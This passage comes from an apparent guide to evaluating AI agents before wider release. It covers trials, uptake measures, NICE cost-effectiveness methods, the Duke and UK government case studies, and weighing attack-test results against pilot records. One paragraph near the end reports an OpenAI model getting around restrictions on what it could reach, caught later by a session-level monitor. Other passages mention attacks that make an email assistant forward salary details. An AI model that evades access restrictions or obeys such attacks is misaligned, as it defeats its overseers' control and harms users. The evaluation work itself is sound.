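The team can also randomise the launch itself, which takes little extra time if it was going to admit people in groups anyway. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for a renewal agent and a lottery admits half of them. If 80% of people renew on time without the agent, the comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 2.2 percentage points. The team will have the result once it has followed both groups for long enough to see who renewed. It will want to look at the figures before then, so it needs the same kind of stopping rules as for harm.

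Fosset and colleagues favour adaptive platform trials for products that change constantly. In these trials, researchers add new versions and drop weak ones while keeping the same recruitment, measurements and comparison group. Righetti similarly suggests a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models appear, and says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

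The team has to compare people who joined at the same time. If version 2 enters in March, the team should compare its users with people assigned to the comparison group from March onwards, because January's users may have had harder tasks. If researchers study both groups at the same time and keep one definition of success, a change in medical guidelines during the trial affects both groups, so Fosset and colleagues seem too pessimistic in warning that such a change could ruin the results. The danger is much greater in a before-and-after comparison.

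Platform trials can also reduce the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone some version of it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone was given the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

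The pilot covered a single task, and it can't show how either model compares with no AI. A team that tests each new version only against the previous one could keep improving an agent that still does less good than the service it replaced. The team should keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old service for as long as people will accept that.

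## Whether a pilot's results survive wider use

A randomised trial can show that an agent saved time for the people who took part, on the tasks they did and with the help they had. A wider release usually changes all three. People who never asked for the agent are given it, and a help page replaces weekly visits from a developer. Researchers have rarely followed AI systems into wider use, even in medicine. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which covers work up to February 2026, found only 18 studies that evaluated clinical AI after its development, and few of those tracked a system in live use.

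### What implementation researchers count

Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, define eight "implementation outcomes", which Proctor first proposed with other colleagues in 2011. A team could count each of them for an email assistant:

| Outcome | Meaning | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | People find it satisfactory | Share of users who say they would keep it |
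| Appropriateness | It seems to fit the setting or problem | Share of staff who say it suits the mail they handle |
| Feasibility | People can use it successfully in that setting | Share of new users who connect a mailbox and finish one task without help |
| Adoption | People decide to use it, or start to | Share of staff with access who use it in the first month |
| Fidelity | People use it as intended | Share of drafts that users open and read before approving |
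| Implementation cost | What it costs to introduce | Hours of training, support and security review per active user |
| Penetration | Share of eligible people who receive it | Active users divided by all staff with a mailbox |
| Sustainability | Use continues | Share of first-month users still active after six months |

The 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed mostly measured opinions and early use. About 52% examined acceptability, but only 16% examined penetration, 16% sustainability and 8% cost. Teams that run agents have less excuse for this imbalance because their logs already record most of what users do. Few of the studies tested whether better implementation led to better health, so high uptake is not evidence of benefit.

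*RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) explains a five-part framework for evaluating a treatment's uptake as well as its effect. Suppose a health system offers a prescription-renewal agent to its 12 clinics. Reach is the number and share of eligible patients who use the agent, and how closely they resemble those who don't. Effectiveness is the change in on-time renewals, together with any harm. Adoption is the number and share of clinics that agree to offer the agent, and of their staff who take part. Implementation covers how consistently staff follow the procedure, what they change and what it costs. Maintenance is whether the clinics still offer the agent at least six months later, and whether patients still get their pills on time.

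People often confuse reach with adoption. If 11 of the 12 clinics offer the agent but only 5% of their patients use it, adoption is 92% and reach is about 5%. A team that reported only adoption would make a barely used product look like a success. Reach can also be high but uneven. Glasgow and colleagues cite a workplace health programme that employees with higher incomes and more education were more likely to join.

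### How 10 minutes becomes two

Suppose an email assistant saves its pilot users 10 minutes a day. In the wider release it reaches 60% of staff, meaning that they have a working version and know about it. Half of those adopt it, and 70% of their use is as intended. (For an office tool, staff are both the people who use it and the people who benefit, so "adoption" here means adoption by individuals, not by clinics.) If other use brings no benefit, the average gain across all staff is:

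10 minutes × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.1 minutes a day

If 3,000 people in an organisation of 10,000 use the assistant and save an average of seven minutes each a day, the total saving is 350 hours a day. Multiplying the pilot result of ten minutes per person by the number of staff would have predicted 1,667 hours. A survey of users would miss most of the difference because it would leave out the 7,000 people who don't use the assistant.

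The calculation also helps the team decide what to fix. Extending access to 90% of staff would raise the average to about 3.2 minutes, if the extra staff behaved like the rest. Improving training so that 90% of use was as intended would raise it to only 2.7 minutes.

This calculation can easily count the same loss twice. If only 90% of use was as intended in the pilot, the 10 minutes already reflects some wasted use, and the last factor should be 0.7 ÷ 0.9, which gives 2.3 minutes. The assumption that other use brings no benefit may also be too generous. If correcting the misused 30% takes each user a minute and a half a day, the average gain falls to about 1.7 minutes.

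Harm can rise while the benefit falls. Suppose most harmful emails come from uses the team never intended, such as drafting legal threats. If those uses grow from 5% of emails in the pilot to 30% in the wider release, the share of emails that are harmful could be nearly six times as high, even as the average benefit falls by four-fifths.

### Why effects shrink, and when they grow

Later users are usually less motivated than volunteers. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes an attempt to allow for this in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word and Outlook. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The two groups were about equally satisfied, which is mildly reassuring. But the comparison depends on a diary that only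 32% of licence holders returned, and the least interested may have been the least likely to return it.

Each user also gets less support in wider use. Two people can answer every question from 50 pilot users, but they probably can't do the same for 5,000. If the pilot's benefit came partly from that help, the team should either pay to provide it to all users or run part of the pilot without it.

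Wider use also brings cases that differ from those in the pilot. Fosset and colleagues cite research on models that predict how patients with schizophrenia will respond to treatment. The models were accurate in the setting that supplied their training data and close to random elsewhere. A difficult setting can also cause problems, as it did for a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, in photographs of the eye. The system had performed about as well as specialists on stored images. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers studied its use in clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, and slow internet connections delayed results that were supposed to be almost immediate.

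Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the patient leaves without an answer. If a system is right about 90% of the images it accepts and rejects a fifth of all images, only 72% of patients get a correct result at that visit. The Thai problems are old, and better lighting or equipment could fix many of them, but no test on stored images could have revealed a bright room or a slow connection. For an agent, the equivalents might be a shared mailbox, an old browser or a clinic that keeps its records on paper.

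Effects can also grow as users share good methods and the team fixes faults that the pilot revealed. Some products become more useful as more people have them. A calendar assistant that can arrange a meeting by itself only when both people use it can handle about 1% of two-person meetings when 10% of staff have it, and 25% when half do. A pilot may also leave out the people who would gain most. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than others, so a pilot with few of them would have understated Copilot's value.

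### Studying benefit and uptake together

A team that waits for proof of benefit before it studies uptake may find that people have no use for the proven product. Hybrid studies examine both at once. Curran, Landes and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies*, describe three types, which differ in emphasis:

| Type | Main question | When it fits | Example for a renewal agent |
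|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it work? | Evidence of benefit is weak, and little is known about obstacles to use | Randomly assign patients to the agent or usual care, and record why staff or patients avoid it |
| 2 | Does it work, and does the plan for introducing it work? | There is some evidence, the product needs some adaptation, and the plan is ready to test | Randomly assign patients to the agent and clinics to one of two training courses |
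| 3 | Which way of introducing it works best? | Evidence is strong and the product needs little change | Give every clinic the agent, randomly assign the training, and keep checking on-time renewals |

Curran and colleagues suggest basing the choice on how strong the evidence of benefit is, how much the product will have to change for its new users, how much the team knows about obstacles, and whether it has a rollout plan ready to test. They warn that even type 1 may be too soon for a product whose safety nobody has established.

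Type 3 relies on earlier evidence of benefit, which may concern an older version of the agent. Most consumer agents therefore probably belong in type 1 or 2 for longer than their developers would like. Developers find type 3 tempting because uptake is easy to measure and they usually believe in the benefit already.

### A record-search assistant at Duke

Scout, an assistant used by Duke University's health system in North Carolina, searches a patient's record and answers questions with links to the source of each claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. In a randomised trial across seven specialties in late 2025, Scout cut the time clinicians spent on a task by 37.6%, and its answers met preset standards for accuracy, completeness and relevance. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines Scout's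 uptake after the trial.

Access expanded first to 213 people who had worked with Scout's developers, then to specialty groups, and on 9 July 2026 to 8,306 clinicians' accounts. Each new user had to complete a course that took about 11 minutes. By 6 August, 32.2% of eligible clinicians had taken the course and 77.9% of those had used Scout, so about 25% of all eligible clinicians had used it.

That is fast uptake for four weeks, but continued use is less certain. Among earlier users, 60% used Scout in the month after they started and 46% in the sixth month. If the July users follow the same pattern, about one in nine eligible clinicians will use it in the sixth month. The figure could well be higher, because more people were still joining and recent starters had been more likely to return. Of those who started in June, 75% came back the next month, compared with 54% of those who started in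 March.

The study did not measure whether Scout still cut task time by 37.6% after the launch. There is some reason to doubt it, because users asked for different kinds of tasks, and a time saving on one kind may not apply to another. Half of senior doctors' requests were for summaries, while nurses, who had joined through the earlier stages, most often asked Scout to evaluate something, such as a score or a patient's eligibility for treatment. Duke could have made the launch a hybrid study by continuing to time a random sample of tasks with and without Scout.

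Some of Scout's results held up or improved. Its typical response time stayed between 33 and 38 seconds in the weeks after launch, although Scout was processing more than twice as much text as before. The median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August, partly because the team had phased out a setting that searched a patient's whole history.

Expansion also revealed faults. In the trial, reviewers had checked 187 of Scout's claims and found no invented content. But in April 2026, clinicians testing Scout on a new task, writing discharge summaries, found that it sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The errors looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot them. The team told Scout to copy doses word for word and never calculate them, first in that task and later for every user. No affected summary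 reached a patient's chart.

Clinicians can save an instruction to Scout as a "SmartTask" and use it again with other patients. Duke requires more evidence as more people share one:

| Stage | Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients |
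| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 runs evaluated, including for safety; training material; results sent to the central team |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible for that use | Continuing automated checks of facts and consistency, with major problems reported to the governing committee |

By August, clinicians had used 752 SmartTasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two had completed approval for the whole system. Yeh and colleagues report that the other 750 stayed with individuals or small groups, where system-wide approval was unnecessary, and that the approval process began only during the study. The low number of approvals therefore doesn't mean that Duke rejected the rest. Many clinicians probably never wanted to share an instruction they had written for themselves.

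Matching the evidence to the number of users is sensible, and teams could do the same for agents' saved workflows. It lets people experiment without long reviews, and Duke can check its logs to see who used a SmartTask if somebody later finds a fault in it. But the early thresholds are low. With five patients, "more than 85%" means five successes out of five, and a SmartTask that fails one time in 10 would pass 59% of the time. Even 30 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. They are tolerable for a tool that only reads records and whose users check its answers, but would be far too low for an agent that sends messages or orders drugs.

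### GOV.UK Chat and the Copilot trials

The British government has published evaluations of several AI assistants and reported what it did next. One of them, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions using the government's website but takes no actions for its users, so it carries less risk than an agent. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. The team's methods included timed tasks, diaries, surveys, interviews and expert scoring of answers.

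Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, under a strict standard that could count an incomplete answer as inaccurate. Chat answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. The service reported that its safeguards had stopped all 508 attempts to trick Chat into giving a harmful answer, though it could count only the attempts it recognised.

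The evidence on satisfaction is much weaker. The service reported that 73% of app users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot. With so few responses, the true share who found Chat useful could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 84%, even if the respondents were typical of the 641.

The service opened Chat to all users of the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks and that performance matched the pilot's, but it gives no new accuracy figure. Opening without publicity was a good intermediate stage because it let the team watch ordinary users before a surge of new ones.

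Those users seem to have been less engaged than the pilot's. People in the app pilot asked about 4.2 questions each in four weeks, compared with about 1.9 each in up to seven weeks during the quiet opening. Many of the later users may have got what they needed from one answer, and some joined only near the end, but a drop like this is to be expected when a tool moves from recruited testers to the public. The app had 563,000 registered users, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so only about 1.4% had tried Chat. That low share is weak evidence about demand because the opening was not publicised.

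The savings reported in a pilot may overstate the average for everyone given the tool. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day in a three-month trial with 20,000 licences. The figure came from users' own estimates, with no comparison group. Only 2% of survey respondents had never used Copilot, but usage records showed that about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a given month. If the inactive people saved nothing, the average for all licence holders would be closer to 21 minutes.

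The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. It adjusted for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this better evidence than the 26-minute estimate, but it still relies on self-reported times and on users who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them. The Department for Business and Trade subtracted the time that staff spent on outputs they never used and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. It found small savings on most tasks, but no evidence that they had made the department more productive.

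In April 2025, just after its Copilot trial ended, the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version, which the trial had not covered. The trial had tested the paid version, which can search the department's own documents, and only with head-office staff. The free version cannot search those documents, and it also went to staff in job centres. One of the largest time savings in the trial had been in searching for information, at 26 minutes a day. The department acknowledges in its evaluation that its evidence does not cover the free version.

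## Whether the benefits justify the costs and risks

Once a team has estimated an agent's benefits and harms, it can use the methods of health technology assessment (HTA) to decide whether the agent is worth its cost. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), one of the best-known HTA bodies, advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and products to use.

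### How assessors compare costs and benefits

Assessors first choose a comparator, the care people would otherwise get, and then estimate how the new product would change outcomes and costs. In its standard method, NICE counts health effects on patients and, when relevant, their carers, along with costs to the NHS and social services. It usually measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

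To combine the two, assessors divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs and compare the result with a threshold. Ideally, the threshold reflects how much health the same money would buy elsewhere, though *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* notes that an official threshold may not. Suppose a prescription-renewal agent costs a health service an extra £200,000 a year and gains its patients eight QALYs, at £25,000 each. If the service could gain a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, the same money would buy 10, so adopting the agent would lose two. If a QALY elsewhere costs £30,000, the money would buy fewer than seven, so the agent is worth adopting. NICE's threshold range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until 2026, when NICE updated its manual to change it.

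An agent can be cost-effective even if it makes care slightly worse. If patients lose two quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) because of an agent that saves £100,000, the health service could use the savings to gain five QALYs at £20,000 each. But those gains may go to other patients.

Assessors must also consider who bears the risk of a wrong decision. In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) explain that if a health service waits for definitive evidence, the company carries the financial risk, and patients miss out if the product turns out to be good. If the service adopts early, it takes on the financial risk. A bad product then harms other patients too, because the money would have paid for their care.

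### NICE's standards for digital products

NICE asks for more evidence as the possible harm increases. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated August 2022) contains 21 standards and sorts products into three tiers by intended purpose.

| Tier | Purpose | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no effect on individual patients that anyone is likely to measure | An electronic prescribing system that gives no advice about particular patients | A successful pilot in UK care |
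| B | Helps people communicate, keep a health diary or find general health information | A symptom diary | A successful pilot in UK care |
| C | Informs or guides clinical decisions, diagnoses or treats | Software that helps a doctor diagnose an irregular heartbeat | A successful pilot and evidence of effectiveness; for treatments, at least one high-quality study that tests the product's effect, preferably a randomised trial |

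Companies in every tier should estimate the effect on the buyer's budget and agree on a plan for tracking use and performance. If the cost is large for that buyer, they should also provide a cost-effectiveness analysis. The framework suggests silent trials for AI products whose performance may depend on local conditions.

An agent like Utah's would probably be in tier C, because it decides whether treatment continues. An agent that only arranges staff rotas would be in tier A. The framework calls for a new evaluation if a company adds a function that changes a product's purpose and tier, which is sensible for agents that gain permissions. But a tool that recommends a renewal and one that issues it could both be in tier C, although the second is much riskier. A separate standard covers this difference only in general terms, by calling for professional oversight that matches the risk. None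 of the 21 standards is specifically about attacks, so a team would have to add its own tests for them.

The framework is voluntary, and NICE says that meeting it does not mean a product has NICE's endorsement or regulatory approval. The 2022 version came out three months before ChatGPT. Its general standards are still useful, but most of its examples are single-purpose software.

### Allowing use while evidence is gathered

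Since 2022, NICE has also run a faster process for promising products with little evidence. This early-use assessment, formerly called early value assessment, typically takes about six months. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee considers whether a product could plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS could manage the risks. It then chooses one of three recommendations: use the product while the company gathers more evidence, use it only with research or other funding from outside the core NHS budget, or don't use it.

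Conditional approval comes with a list of the uncertainties that matter most to the later decision, and the company normally has up to three years to resolve them. The NHS should use the product during that time only if the company is collecting the evidence. NICE also wants greater confidence in a product's value when early use involves large, irrecoverable costs. *LEARNING WHILE USING*, a review of recent decisions, describes the approach as "managed adoption", in which the NHS must be able to contain any remaining uncertainty.

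In October 2026, NICE published draft guidance on AI tools that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans. It would allow five tools for two years and asks for more research on two others, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*. The companies would have to show how accurate the tools are and how they affect biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' health. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan warned that spotting abnormalities well is different from improving patients' outcomes, and that the tools might not work equally well for every group.

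NICE makes many of these decisions before it knows how much good a product does. In *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues count 236 products in 33 evaluations, 28 of which used the early process. Of the 27 published evaluations, 23 recommended conditional or routine use of at least some products, and 15 listed insufficient data on effectiveness as an essential gap.

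Conditional approval is defensible if the missing evidence arrives, but there is reason to doubt that it will. Lovell and colleagues, who carry out assessments for NICE, wrote in October 2025 that no product had yet completed its evidence collection. NICE can withdraw its guidance if a company doesn't comply, but the agreements set no quality standards for the data. The researchers worry that companies will fail to collect the data they agreed to, as many did with conditionally approved drugs. A team that approves an agent conditionally should therefore set a date on which approval ends unless the evidence has arrived.

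### What purchasers say they need

In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that evaluates digital health products, published a paper on what buyers need before they expand the use of clinical AI. It reports on a workshop where senior people from health systems, insurers, AI developers, investment firms, universities and federal agencies discussed mental health chatbots and AI that adjusts blood-pressure drugs. The paper is a good guide to what such people want, but it doesn't test whether their proposals work, and it lists no patient groups among the participants.

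The participants wanted evidence requirements that rise with risk, as NICE's do. They also wanted buyers to compare AI with the care patients actually get, which may be poor or nonexistent, rather than with ideal care. PHTI says only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, though its source is a 2003 study. Comparing AI with actual care is right, but buyers can abuse the principle by ignoring cheaper options, such as reminder letters, that could also help patients who now get nothing.

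Purchasers also need an agreed minimum safety standard and measures of patients' health, such as how long it takes to bring blood pressure under control. Participants wanted studies of the whole process, including devices and human oversight, because a service can be bad even if its model is good. They added that health systems will hesitate until somebody settles who is liable when an AI system acts alone and who pays for its work.

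They disagreed about whether every product needs a randomised trial, and about which patients should come first. Low-risk patients are safer to start with, but sicker patients and those without a doctor may gain more. PHTI's compromise is to start with low-risk patients and expand quickly to the others. But a pilot with low-risk patients provides little evidence of how often the agent would harm sicker ones, so expanding to them needs a separate approval decision based on new evidence.

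Workshop participants also discussed a way to avoid repeating studies for each new version. A company would prove once that its method of adjusting doses was safe, and later products using the same method would only need evidence that they followed it. This could work well for a fixed dosing formula, but it is much riskier for an agent built on a language model, because an update can change how the agent gathers and interprets the information that goes into the formula.

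PHTI describes Utah's pilot as renewing prescriptions "without any human involvement", although doctors were reviewing every renewal when the paper came out. The doctors' reviews affect cost as well as safety, and a purchaser who counts only the cost of the agent leaves out the doctors' time.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An agent gives each user £100 of benefit a year and costs £60 a year to provide, which leaves £40. A serious error costs £20,000. The agent breaks even when errors cost £40 per user:

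£40 ÷ £20,000 = 0.002, or 0.2% of users a year

If a pilot has no serious errors in 1,000 user-years (1,000 people for one year, or 2,000 for six months), the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per user per year on the serious error rate. At that rate, errors would cost £60 per user each year and the agent would lose £20 per user, so the pilot can't rule out a net loss. The team would need 1,500 user-years without a serious error to lower the bound to the break-even rate of 0.2%.

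The number of clean user-years required depends heavily on the benefit. If the agent serves people with no other access to care and gives them £160 of benefit, the break-even rate rises to 0.5%, and 600 clean user-years are enough. This supports the PHTI participants' view that less evidence may be acceptable where the alternatives are worse, provided the agent makes no more errors there. If the benefit shrinks to £70 in wider use, the break-even rate falls to 0.05% and the team needs 6,000 clean user-years.

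A pilot may show that a loss is unlikely even if it can't rule one out. Suppose that earlier tests leave an 80% chance that the error rate is 0.05% and a 20% chance that it is 0.4%. The agent would gain £30 per user a year at the lower rate and lose £40 at the higher one. A pilot of 1,000 user-years with no errors would cut the chance of the higher rate from 20% to less than 1%. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies would tend to look at the expected gain, now nearly £30 per user a year, and a safety team at the 0.3% upper bound on the error rate. The expected gain is the better guide if the 80% and 20% come from good tests, but the bound is safer if they are little more than guesses.

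### What it is worth to wait

Now suppose the team has not run that pilot and must decide whether to release the agent, which people will use for three years. The average gain is £16 per user a year (80% of £30 minus 20% of £40). The team could instead spend six months finding out the error rate, then release the agent only if the rate is low. Or it could release the agent now and withdraw it after six months if the rate proves high. Without discounting later years, the expected gains per user are:

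| Choice | First six months | Next two and a half years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | £8 | £40 | £48 |
| Wait six months, then release only if the rate is low | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Release now, and withdraw after six months if the rate is high | £8 | £60 | £68 |

If the release is irreversible, learning the rate first is worth £12 per user, after subtracting the cost of the six-month delay. The expected gain from learning more before deciding is called the value of information. A study would be worthwhile at up to £12 million with a million expected users, but only up to £12,000 with 1,000 users. Lovell and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation for early assessments, including the cost of reversing a decision, but they say that assessors often lack the time or expertise. NICE does not require it.

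Immediate release is the best option only if the team can actually withdraw the agent and has reason to. Waiting for a study that would reveal the rate is better if the team has less than a 60% chance of noticing a high rate, or if withdrawal would cost more than £40 per user. Lovell and colleagues point out that a health service usually can't recover what it spent on training and new computer systems, and may have to pay more to remove a product.

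Waiting becomes less attractive when products change quickly. If people will use this agent for only one year, waiting gains £12 per user, while releasing it now gains £16, even if the release can't be reversed. The two gains are equal if people will use it for 18 months. So a six-month study of a single version may not be worthwhile if its successor will arrive within a year, unless the findings also apply to the successor.

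Immediate release may feel worse to the people affected than the table suggests. With a million users and the higher error rate, about 2,000 people would suffer a serious error in the first six months. Withdrawing the agent would protect everyone else but could not help them. A release to 10,000 people would cause about 20 serious errors in that time at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, a large enough difference to tell the rates apart if somebody records the errors. The smaller release would give up nearly all of the extra £8 per user but expose far fewer people, which seems a good trade when money can't repair the harm.

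### What an average can hide

The example includes only the agent's users, but its mistakes may also affect other people. If an email assistant's messages waste £20 of recipients' time per user each year, the expected gain of £16 becomes a loss of £4. In health care, NICE's method would include some effects on other people, such as harm to a carer, but would usually leave out a cost to a patient's employer. An agent that sends messages or makes bookings often affects people who don't use it, so its evaluators should ask some of them what harm it has caused them.

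An agent can also benefit users on average while leaving one group worse off. Suppose the error rate is 0.05% for 90% of users and 0.55% for the other 10%, who use the agent in a second language. The average error rate is 0.1%, and the average gain is £20 per user. But users in the majority gain £30 each, while those in the minority lose £70 each. The overall gain would be larger if the team withheld the agent from the second group until it had fixed the problem, though those people would then wait longer for any benefit. The team would probably have to recruit extra second-language users to detect the problem in a pilot.

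NICE asks companies to consider inequalities and describe what they have done to reduce bias. In MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the UK commission's chairs write that people want the effects of medical AI considered for everyone, not just the majority. Neither source specifies how much extra benefit for the majority would justify a loss to the minority. A team should at least publish the results for each group so that others can see what trade-off it made.

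Average costs are least useful for judging catastrophic risks. Suppose each of a million users has an independent 0.05% chance each year of a serious error costing £20,000. About 500 people would suffer one each year, and the average cost would be £10 per user. A 0.05% yearly chance of a fault that harms all million users at once has the same average cost, but the fault would cost £20 billion in the year it happened. There would probably be no warning in the pilot, and withdrawing the agent afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. No realistic pilot could show whether the yearly chance was 0.05% or 0.5%, and at 0.5% the agent would no longer be worth having.

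Health services can reasonably judge many small, independent harms by their average, because they treat enough patients for good and bad luck to balance out, but this doesn't work for a single fault that affects everyone. Lovell and colleagues make the related point that low-risk products with many users may carry as much total risk as high-risk products with few. For agents, setting a separate limit on the largest possible loss is probably better than adding a very uncertain estimate of it to the average. For example, the team could cap how many irreversible actions the agent can take per hour across all users.

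### The cost of delay

Delaying release can also harm people, but this harm is harder to see because nobody files an incident report about it. If the agent in the example has the lower error rate, a million users would lose £15 million in benefits during a six-month delay. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that comparison is fair, delaying public use until the cars had driven enough to compare deaths would have left hundreds more people in injury crashes.

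The argument that delaying an agent deprives people of its benefits requires good evidence of those benefits, which developers often lack when they make it. For example, nobody can say how much patients would lose from a six-month delay to Doctronic's agent, because Utah put off measuring most of the benefits.

Postponing the evaluation can also make it impossible. Lovell and colleagues cite "Buxton's law", the idea that it always seems too early to evaluate a new technology properly until suddenly it is too late. Early use with a firm end date avoids both problems if harm is visible and reversible. If an agent can cause irreversible harm, the team can often release the safer functions first, so that people get some of the benefit while the team studies the rest.

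### Using these methods outside health care

Most of this reasoning applies equally to an email assistant or a shopping agent. A team can compare the agent with what people would otherwise use, list who gains and who loses, ask for more evidence as the stakes rise, and calculate whether waiting is worthwhile.

Assessments of AI agents lack an agreed unit for weighing benefits against harms. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) lets health assessors compare a cancer drug with a hip operation, however imperfectly, but no similar unit puts an hour saved, a leaked message and a worker's loss of skill on the same scale. Hourly pay gives time a rough price, but it makes an hour saved for a lawyer count for more than an hour saved for a cleaner. Most consumer companies also have no equivalent of NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, because they aren't dividing a fixed public budget among competing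 needs.

In health care, NICE allows assessors who can't express results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to use a cost-consequences analysis, which lists the effects separately without adding them up. A team can then work out how highly people would have to value one effect to change the decision. If an assistant saves an organisation 350 hours every working day but sends one private message a week to the wrong person, it saves 1,750 hours for each disclosure. At £20 an hour, that is £35,000 before the cost of licences. The organisation would have to decide whether that saving justifies a disclosure, and it should ask the people whose messages might leak.

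People harmed by an AI agent may have no say in its purchase. A public health service often pays both for a product and for treating the injuries it causes, so it has a reason to count both. A company that sells an email assistant earns the subscription fee, while a stranger may be harmed if the assistant leaks a message. Participants in the PHTI workshop heard that developers may have to accept liability when their systems act alone. Similar liability outside health care would give companies a stronger reason to consider harm to strangers.

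## Deciding to expand, hold or withdraw

By the time a team reaches a decision gate, it may have attack results, a failure forecast, a pilot record and an estimate of the benefit. These often support different decisions. Results from the attack tests and the pilot are especially likely to conflict, even when both are accurate.

### When attack tests and pilot records disagree

In the table below, attacks "fail" if their success rate stays under a limit the team set beforehand. A pilot is "clean" if it recorded no serious harm and ordinary errors stayed under a separate limit.

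| Attack tests | Pilot | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks fail | Clean | The agent resists known attacks and makes few common mistakes | Expand by one step, if the benefit justifies it |
| Attacks fail | Troubled | The agent has an ordinary fault, or the testers looked for the wrong failures | Hold, fix the fault, add it to the tests and repeat the pilot |
| Attacks succeed | Clean | Few attackers came, or people stopped the harmful actions | Decide by severity, reversibility and attackers' incentives |
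| Attacks succeed | Troubled | The agent is unsafe even at its present exposure | Remove permissions at once, and withdraw the agent if the harm is serious |

Even the best combination of evidence justifies only the next step. If a pilot in which 2,000 users approve every email finds no problems, that is a reason to try the assistant with fewer approvals, but not to give it to a million people with none.

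An agent can do well in tests but badly in real use, as OpenAI found with a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model kept trying where earlier ones would have given up, and sometimes got around restrictions on what it could reach. Pre-release tests had missed this behavior, which OpenAI discovered during limited use by its own staff. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the rest to be minor and restored limited access. These steps were sensible, but the company published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

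The decision is harder when testers' attacks succeed but the pilot had no incidents. If testers can often make an email assistant accept a pointless meeting, which the user can cancel later, the team could reasonably expand while it works on a fix. If the same attack can make the assistant forward salary details to a stranger, the clean record should count for almost nothing, because there may have been no attackers during the pilot.

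The pilot's clean record is stronger evidence if someone reliably stops harmful actions and will keep doing so. Utah's officials could accept a worrying red-team report while a doctor checked every prescription renewal in advance, but that reasoning no longer applies once those checks end.

A larger release also gives attackers a stronger incentive. Suppose an attack costs £5,000 to develop, reaches one user in 200, succeeds 10% of the time, and earns the attacker £20 per success. The attacker can expect to earn a penny per user, or £10 from a pilot with 1,000 users and £10,000 from a release to a million. The attack only recovers its cost at 500,000 users, so smaller stages could see no attacks simply because attacking them would lose money.

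Srivastava gives a formula for when the risk of getting caught will deter someone. Let G be what an abuser gains if nobody notices, C what they lose if caught, and T what they would earn by behaving honestly. If the chance of detection is p, abuse pays on average when (1 − p)G − pC is greater than T, which means:

p < (G − T) / (G + C)

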